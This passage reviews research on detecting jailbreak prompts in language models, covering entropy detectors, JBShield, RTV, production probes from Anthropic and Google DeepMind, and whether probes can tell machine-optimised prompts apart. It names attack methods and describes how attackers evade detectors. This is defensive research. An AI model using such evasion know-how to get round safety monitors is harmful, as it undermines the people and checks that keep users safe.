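Suppose m = 2, s = 1, k = 0 and h = 3.5:

| Token | Part of prompt | H | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
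| 1 | Request | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Request | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | Request | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Request | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | Suffix | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | Suffix | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 7 | Suffix | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 8 | Suffix | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3.8 (alarm) |

No single token is very unusual, but the changes in the suffix all go in the same direction and add up, while those in the request cancel out. The detector also estimates that the suffix begins just after W was last zero, here at token 5.

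Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on six chat models from the Llama-2, Vicuna and Qwen2.5 families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used the same 1,012 attacks and 1,012 perplexity-matched harmless prompts on which whole-prompt perplexity had done no better than chance. Of the attacks, 200 came from GCG, 200 from AutoDAN, 312 from AdvPrompter, 100 from a beam search called BEAST and 200 from a genetic algorithm.

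They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The baseline is 0.67, the score of a detector that flags every prompt in this balanced set. The entropy detector scored between 0.77 and 0.85, and the best windowed perplexity filter for each model scored between 0.74 and 0.83. The entropy detector's advantage was 0.08 in Llama-2-7B but practically zero in Vicuna-7B.

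Adding up scores across tokens improved detection whether the score was each token's entropy or its surprise, so entropy itself doesn't explain the improvement. In Llama-2-7B, the same rule raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.82 for entropy and from 0.73 to 0.87 for surprise. The researchers kept entropy because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it.

Some of the improvement may come from prompt length, since a sum can keep growing as a text gets longer, while an average doesn't. The researchers describe matching the harmless prompts to the attacks by perplexity, not by length, and half of the harmless prompts came from a dataset of questions, which tend to be short. Repeating the test with prompts of equal length would show how much length contributes.

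### False alarms and new types of attack

The researchers report detection and false-alarm rates on Llama-2-7B for a separate, smaller set of 724 attacks and just under 800 harmless prompts. They also varied the perplexity of the harmless prompts relative to that of the fluent attacks, and chose a new threshold each time.

| Perplexity of harmless prompts | Entropy: attacks caught | False alarms | Windowed perplexity: attacks caught | False alarms |
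|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to fluent attacks | 84% | 29% | 82% | 37% |
| Twice as high | 83% | 20% | 80% | 49% |
| Three times as high | 84% | 18% | 100% | 99% |

In the last row, the windowed filter flagged nearly every prompt, even at its best. The entropy detector did much better, but it still flagged 18% to 29% of harmless prompts, which is too many for a chat service to block. Those harmless prompts were deliberately difficult, so the rate on ordinary traffic may well be lower.

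Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest using the detector to decide which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, a separate language model that checks for unsafe content. In a test on 17,297 prompts, of which 724 were attacks, this cut calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard by 42%. The share of attacks caught fell from 85% to 82%, but a larger share of the alarms were correct.

However, LLaMA Guard looks for harmful content, while the entropy detector looks for a change partway through the prompt. The researchers report that plain malicious requests have much the same entropy as the system prompt. A plain request for malware could therefore skip LLaMA Guard, leaving only the model's own safety training to stop it. The test didn't measure this, because every attack in the stream had a suffix.

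To test the detector on unfamiliar attacks, the researchers set the threshold using all but one type of attack and then tested it on the remaining type. Average F1 scores fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below windowed perplexity, at 0.47 to 0.51. (The comparison favoured windowed perplexity, since the researchers chose its best window for each test.)

Most of the fall in these scores probably comes from having fewer attacks in each test. A detector that caught 84% of 200 attacks and wrongly flagged 29% of 1,012 harmless prompts would have an F1 of about 0.51, even if the new attacks were no harder to detect. So this detector may generalise reasonably well to new attacks, but there is no good evidence that it does so better than a windowed perplexity filter.

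All these signals come from the model's output probabilities, not from particular units, so they can't show whether the model processes gibberish by a distinct mechanism. The detector also can't identify which prompts were machine-generated, because a person who pastes an error log after a question may cause the same sustained rise in entropy.

### From origin probes to JBShield

A more direct detector of machine origin could use the sparse probes that separated evil twins from natural prompts in 17 models. It would read an intermediate layer and flag any prompt whose activations resemble those of an optimised one. But the optimised prompts in that study were gibberish, so the probes' high accuracy doesn't show how often such a detector would catch fluent attacks. Even a detector that worked as intended would let handwritten jailbreaks through, because they aren't machine-optimised.

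*JBShield* (2025) looks for harmful content and attack intent instead. According to Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, it works as follows:

1. It compares the activations of harmful and harmless prompts at the last token and extracts the main direction in which they differ, the toxic direction.
2. It does the same for jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts, which gives the jailbreak direction. Each direction comes from the layer where the two groups differ most.
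3. For a new prompt, it measures how far the activations differ from the harmless average along the toxic direction, and from the harmful average along the jailbreak direction. It uses cosine similarity for both.
4. It flags the prompt only if both scores are above their thresholds.

A plain request for malware should score high only on the toxic direction, so JBShield would leave it to the model's safety training.

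JBShield computes a separate jailbreak direction for each type of attack, using 30 examples of that type. Derya and Sunar point out that it therefore assumes the defender knows which type of attack a new prompt might be. A defender could run the detectors for all attack types on every prompt, but each detector would add false alarms.

Attackers can weaken a detector by optimising against it. About half of such attacks succeeded in Derya and Sunar's re-evaluation of JBShield, whose paper had reported "exceptional robustness".

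### A detector that needs no examples of jailbreaks

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures the cosine similarity between a prompt's activations and the refusal direction for the last five tokens at each of three layers, which gives 15 numbers. They calibrated it on 100 harmless and 100 plain harmful prompts, with no jailbreaks. RTV flags prompts that don't resemble either group.

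Suppose RTV used only one of the 15 numbers, and that number averaged 0 for harmless prompts and 0.5 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. A jailbreak with a value of 0.2 would be four standard deviations from the harmless mean and six from the harmful mean. RTV takes the smaller distance as the score, so the jailbreak would score 4. With all 15 numbers, RTV uses Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for correlations between them. The researchers set the threshold so that 5% of the calibration prompts exceeded it.

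They tested it on Llama-3-8B with 50 prompts for each of nine standard attacks. The first row below covers jailbreaks collected from the internet. SAA, DrAttack and Puzzler are other published attack methods.

| Attack | JBShield (calibrated on this type) | RTV (no jailbreaks in calibration) |
|---|---|---|
| Collected jailbreaks | 91% | 96% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| SAA | 100% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
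| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| DrAttack | 97% | 100% |
| Puzzler | 99% | 100% |
| Translation into Zulu | 99% | 100% |
| Base64 encoding | 97% | 100% |

These figures are impressive for a detector built without any jailbreak examples. But RTV missed 42% of PAIR's fluent jailbreaks and 28% of AutoDAN's. JBShield did better on both, though the columns may not be strictly comparable. With 50 prompts, every detection rate is a multiple of 2%, so JBShield's 91% and 97% must come from a different set of prompts or a different measure.

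RTV doesn't seem to detect machine origin. It caught every attack that used Zulu or Base64, neither of which requires a search, and missed many fluent machine-generated attacks. It probably responds to anything that makes a prompt unlike the calibration prompts. The harmless calibration prompts came from Alpaca, a set of English instructions, so harmless questions in Zulu might trigger RTV at far above the 5% rate. The researchers didn't test this.

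RTV also detected all 164 prompts from the attacks on JBShield that motivated RTV's design, and 81% of them with a stricter threshold that allowed 1% false alarms. This is weaker evidence than the results on standard attacks, because the researchers designed RTV after studying how the attacks on JBShield affected the refusal direction.

None of these detectors picks out units that only attacks use. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, selected individual feed-forward units, but their aim was to make training text classifiers to withstand attacks more efficient. They ranked the units by importance on ordinary training data and removed the bottom quarter. Attacks computed on the smaller network still worked well enough on the full one to be useful for training. This fits the idea that attacks work through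 units that ordinary inputs also need, but it is weak evidence because three quarters of the units remained and the attacks changed activations directly instead of the prompt.

### Anthropic's probes for dangerous exchanges

Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a paper in January 2026 on probes for production systems. Both companies trained their probes to recognise harmful content.

Anthropic's first system, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to check the user's input and the model's output. These classifiers were trained on synthetic examples based on written rules about harmful and permissible content. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, added a linear probe on the protected model's activations, trained to predict whether an exchange contains harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear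 weapons.

The probe reads all layers and updates its score at each token. Training averages the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token does not raise an alarm. The entropy detector also needs a sustained signal, but the probe has learned to recognise dangerous material.

A probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate four-billion-parameter classifier would need about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

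The probe passes some exchanges to a larger classifier rather than refusing them itself, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long shadow deployment, the system scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

That 0.05% is an upper limit on wrongful refusals, because some of those exchanges may really have been dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with the 0.38% reported for the original system, but their table also gives 0.036% for a version with two external classifiers and no probe. The new system's clearer benefits were that it used about an eighth as much compute as that version and that it resisted attack. In about 1,700 hours of testing, people who tried to break it found one serious vulnerability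 and no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

### Google DeepMind's probes for cyber misuse

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google put into Gemini, but the error rates below are for the research versions. The probe they selected reads one middle layer, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table compares it with a simple linear probe that averages over the whole prompt and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the text.

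| Test | Selected probe | Averaging probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: legitimate security questions | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| False alarms: very long coding prompts | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Missed: plain attack requests | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Missed: requests in very long prompts | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Missed: requests with known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
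| Missed: requests rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

The probes were not trained on very long prompts, jailbreaks or requests rewritten as stories. The averaging probe failed on nearly all attacks in very long prompts because one harmful sentence hardly changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. A long request hides a gibberish suffix from an ordinary perplexity filter in the same way.

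Surprisingly, the selected probe missed fewer requests with a jailbreak than without one. This may be because the jailbreaks included GCG-style suffixes, which come after the request and so can't change the activations at its tokens. A probe that uses the highest-scoring stretch of the prompt can still detect the request, whereas the suffix dilutes an average over the whole prompt. This explanation doesn't apply to jailbreaks that come before the request or change its wording. Longer prompts also give the selected probe more chances to produce a high score.

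If suffixes do leave the evidence of a harmful request intact at earlier positions, that is one of the more useful results of mechanism research for defenders.

The selected probe did much worse on requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, missing 42% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many but costs over 10,000 times as much to run. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest using both. Passing the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe outputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

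Neither company built its probe to detect machine-generated text. A detector for such text might catch some of the rewritten stories, since a model wrote them, but it would also flag harmless text that users had asked a model to write.

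## What internal activity can show about a prompt's origin

Melamed and colleagues suggest turning their probes into an alarm for optimised prompts. This relies on an inference from "these activations look like those of optimised prompts" to "a machine search produced this prompt", which holds only if four things are true:

- The probe responds to an effect of the search, not to some other difference between its two groups of training prompts.
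- Prompts from other search methods show the same effect.
- People rarely write prompts that show it.
- Optimised prompts are common enough in the traffic for a flag to be more likely right than wrong.

High accuracy on new prompts from the same two groups doesn't establish any of these.

### The same string gives the same activations

A model's activations depend on its weights and the prompt's tokens, not on how the prompt was produced. If someone copies the machine-optimised prompt "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno" from a research paper and types it into the model used in the search, the model receives the same tokens as it did then, and every activation is identical apart from rounding. A search can also produce a prompt that a person might write. For example, a search for prompts that make a model answer in German could find "Please answer in German."

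Different prompts almost always give different activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove this for standard transformers that generate text in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. For any two different prompts, they treat the distance between the final vectors at the last token as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth that it is either zero for all weights or zero only for a vanishingly small set of them. They rule out the first case by constructing one set of weights that gives the two prompts different vectors. Random starting weights therefore give them different vectors with probability one, and this remains true after training by gradient descent.

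The proof assumes smooth components, and rounding weights to low precision could in principle break it. But in billions of comparisons on six models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same vector. They could also reconstruct the exact prompt from one layer's activations at every position, by trying vocabulary tokens one position at a time until the activations matched.

Activations can identify the text but contain no information about its author beyond what the text suggests. Someone with the prompt and the model's weights could infer anything about the prompt's origin that a probe can detect, although the probe may make this much easier.

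Continuous prompts can be identified from the input alone, because their vectors match no token. But users of a chat service can only send text, and any signal of a text prompt's origin is statistical. Such a signal can show only whether searches produce similar strings more or less often than people do.

### Decodable does not mean used

If activations preserve the whole prompt, a probe can succeed without showing much about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information. They tested for this using part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an older language model. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary the same random label everywhere it appeared, so a probe could learn the task only by memorising words.

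| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference ("selectivity") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes appear equally accurate on grammar, but the more flexible one predicts arbitrary labels almost as well. Its accuracy on grammar is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, although even the linear probe could memorise a lot.

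*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions how to interpret this test. Random labels don't guarantee that the probe learns the task entirely on its own, because a representation that preserves word identity makes the labels easy to look up. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that a property is absent. Barez and colleagues likewise treat low selectivity as a sign that we cannot tell what the probe relied on.

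Belinkov (2021) observes in *Probing Classifiers* that control tasks also suit properties of single words better than properties of whole sentences. Origin is a property of a whole prompt, so the control needs adapting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a useful example. Its probes predicted whether copying a state from a model's reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying succeeded more often for states from early in the reasoning, so the probes could have been detecting only position. To check this, the study shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on them. All 50 of the original probes in its main analysis did better than these controls.

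One could shuffle the labels "optimised" and "natural" among prompts that end in the same token. A probe for prompt origin that relied only on the last token would be as accurate on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

Passing such a test would still not show that the model uses the information. Belinkov reports that Ravichander and others trained models on data in which a certain linguistic property never varied, so the property was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' representations. Elazar and others removed properties from a model's representations and found that those that were easy to decode did not necessarily matter much for predictions.

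In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) make the same comparison within a single probe. The probe detects truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was told to deceive while labelling factual statements "True" or "False". The researchers broke the activations down into thousands of features and ranked them by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Removing features on both lists changed the answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe changed the answer for about 6%, and removing random features changed it for 1%.

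The gap was much narrower when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, with 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. So the probe-only features were relevant to the answer, but the probe's weights alone were a poor guide to which features mattered.

A detector can work by picking up a signal the model doesn't use, but it may then be easier to evade. An attacker can remove such a signal without weakening the prompt, perhaps just by ending the prompt with a full stop. The features that separated evil twins from natural prompts generally mattered no more for the twins than for natural prompts, so a high detection rate would not show that the model has a special mechanism for the twins.

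Attackers can also optimise for activations directly. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar (2026) changed GCG's objective to search for suffixes that reproduce chosen activations at the chat template tokens. The target activations were those Gemma-2-2B would have after a vector for "answer in German" was added. Adding the vector itself at those tokens made the model answer in German for 90% of test prompts, and the suffixes did so for 87%. An attacker could use the same method to search for strings whose activations resemble those of natural prompts, though Akar did not try this.

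### Five other differences between the groups

The optimised prompts in probe studies differ from natural ones in at least five ways that can each give a probe something to detect.

| Difference | Why optimised prompts have it | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Ill-formed syntax | The search's score has no term for grammar | Compare with garbled text that no search selected |
| Rare or under-trained tokens | Most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, and the search does not favour common ones | Match token frequencies |
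| Last token | The search can end on any token, while people often end on a full stop or question mark | Append the same token to every prompt |
| Length | Researchers fix the number of tokens in advance | Match the number of tokens |
| Output | The search is meant to change or improve the answer | Keep pairs with nearly the same output probabilities |

None of the five is the same as machine origin. They tend to occur together, so controlling for one, as the 17-model study did for output, leaves the others uncontrolled.

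A probe meant to detect one property can instead detect another that is correlated with it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may be recognising individual words. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) shows that tokens can mislead probes in a model's first layers. On scrambled prompts, its probes for French gave an average probability of about 50% in the first two layers, and up to 90% for some prompts. By layer 4 the average was below 10%. The study attributes the early signal to a coincidental similarity between tokens. An origin probe that works only in the first few layers might be detecting a similar coincidence.

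### Strange people and fluent machines

People write plenty of text that looks optimised because it is disordered, full of rare tokens, or both. This can happen when they paste error logs or code, switch languages mid-sentence, encode messages in Base64, or make typos. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), which studies probes for malicious inputs, cites a 2026 project by David, Fomin and LeVi on how ordinary typos break probes. Prompts in Zulu or Base64 also trigger the detector RTV, though producing them takes no search.

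Fluent optimised prompts cause errors in the other direction. Akar had GPT-5.5 rewrite suffixes already optimised to elicit German answers as readable text. The rewritten versions still worked 70% of the time on Gemma-2-2B and 93% on Llama-3.2-3B. When the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did the rewriting for Gemma, the result never worked. A probe that had learned to recognise gibberish would probably not flag the readable versions, although they derive from a gradient search.

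Machines can also write gibberish without searching token by token. *Spurious Prompts* instructs a language model to write texts that feel like "unreadable packets" or "alien signals", with varying proportions of gibberish and English. A model that follows these instructions imitates the look of an optimised prompt. If a probe classified the result as the product of a token search, the classification would be wrong, even though a machine wrote the text.

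### Crossing origin with fluency

An experiment could separate origin from fluency by crossing the two, which gives four groups of prompts. The percentages below are invented and show how often three probes would flag each group. One probe responds to disorder, one to machine origin, and one only to a feature peculiar to the gibberish that GCG produces.

| Prompts | Disorder | Machine origin | GCG gibberish |
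|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, written by people | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Garbled, written by people | 98% | 2% | 2% |
| Fluent, found by a search | 2% | 98% | 2% |
| Garbled, found by GCG | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The main probe studies used only the first and last groups. All three kinds of probe give identical results on those groups, so the researchers couldn't tell which kind they had, even with perfect accuracy.

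The prompts in all four groups would need to have the same length, end in the same token and lead to nearly the same output. Garbled human prompts would be the hardest to match, because few random scribbles would produce the same answer as "Name two ways to aerate soil." Researchers could ask people to write the request as terse, broken notes, then keep the notes that produce that answer. But anyone who tries fifty versions and keeps the best is searching by hand, with the same kind of selection as GCG. Researchers could limit this by allowing each person one attempt and applying the same output filter to every group.

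No study seems to have crossed prompt origin with fluency in this way. The closest design comes from research on whether models can distinguish tests from real use. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) suspected that probes for this distinction were detecting the format of benchmark questions. She therefore crossed context (evaluation or ordinary use) with format (structured like a benchmark or free-form) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and matched prompt lengths in the main comparison.

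The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and casual chat. The paired probe was trained on all four groups, so a prompt's format no longer predicted its label. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
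| Ordinary use, free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use, rewritten in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe separated its two training groups almost perfectly but misclassified nearly all the prompts in the other two. Rewriting casual prompts in an academic tone had almost no effect on its output, so the probe was responding to rigid layout rather than formal language. An origin probe that had only learned to detect disorder would fail in the same way, labelling disordered human notes as machine-optimised and fluent optimised prompts as human-written.

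It is doubtful that the paired probe recovers a genuine signal of context, although *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes it that way. Both probes classified all 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as ordinary use, although these are evaluation prompts. The free-form evaluation prompts in training all came from one collection of dialogues, so the paired probe may have learned to recognise that collection.

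An origin probe could fail similarly if its training covered all four groups but only one search method. The final test should therefore use a search method absent from training, such as beam search if the probe was trained on gradient searches. *False Sense of Security* (2025), which argues that probes for malicious inputs fail to generalise, suggests a further check. It used a model to paraphrase instructions, keeping their meaning but changing their phrasing and sentence structure. If a person reworded human prompts in the same way and the origin probe then classified most of them differently, it would probably be responding to style.

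If a probe passed all these tests, researchers could erase the direction it uses and compare the damage to human and machine prompts of equal fluency. Only greater damage to the machine prompts would support the dependence claim. Researchers would also need to check that the model still worked, as Tiwari and colleagues did by confirming that every response after an ablation was still a valid "True" or "False".

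### How often a flag would be right

Even a very accurate origin detector would mostly raise false alarms if optimised prompts were rare. Suppose 100 of every million prompts come from a search. A detector that catches 99% of them raises 99 correct alarms. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 prompts, it raises 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct. In general,

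share of flags that are correct = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of prompts that come from a search, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

| Optimised prompts per million | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |

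The last row could describe a service that people use mainly to test attacks. There, the same activations would be strong evidence that a prompt came from a search, but on an ordinary chat service they would be almost no evidence. The figure of a hundred per million is only an illustration, and the true figure surely differs from service to service.

A false-alarm rate of 0.01% is also hard to establish. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent prompts, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). The 17-model study had at most 1,156 prompt pairs for any of its open models. With no false alarms on about 1,000 natural prompts, the true rate could be 0.3%. At that rate, if 100 prompts per million were optimised, only about 3% of flags would be correct. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take around 30,000 prompts, which would have to include error logs and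 mixed-language text like those in real traffic.

Adding a second detector has limited benefit because both detectors may make the same mistakes. For example, a probe and a perplexity filter could both easily mistake a block of Base64 for a machine-optimised prompt.

Usage records may be better evidence of a prompt's history than internal activity. Thousands of requests differing by a single token, all from one account, would point strongly to a search. But GCG needs gradients, so an attacker typically runs it on their own copy of an open model, and the provider sees only the finished string.

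### Small models and few search methods

The experiments closest to an origin detector are the probes in OPT and in the 17 models, none of which has more than three billion parameters. The 17-model study also used only GCG, and Melamed and colleagues say other methods, such as the fluent searches FLRT and AutoDAN, may behave differently.

Tiwari and colleagues, Devbunova and Akar all published in 2026, but they studied models released in 2024 or 2025 (from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with at most nine billion parameters). One reason for using older, smaller models is that gradient searches and probes both require a model's weights, which companies rarely release for their strongest models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have tested probes on much larger models, but those probes were for detecting harmful content. We therefore don't know whether an origin probe would work on a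 frontier model from 2026. Larger models might process optimised and natural prompts more similarly, and the higher overlap in the bigger OPT model is faint evidence of this. Alternatively, their richer representations might make the two easier to tell apart.

A defender's model is also often different from the one an attacker used to optimise the prompt. Akar optimised a single suffix to make Gemma-2-2B answer 20 training prompts in German, and it worked on 90% of them. On Gemma-2-9B it worked on only 5%, so a suffix can be machine-optimised and still have little effect on the defender's model.

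In a simple experiment, researchers could take strings optimised on one model, run them through a second model on which they have no effect, and train a probe in each model to separate the strings from human prompts. If both probes worked equally well, they would probably be detecting odd text. If the probe in the original model did much better, that would be evidence that it was detecting a signal left by the search when it tuned the strings to that model.
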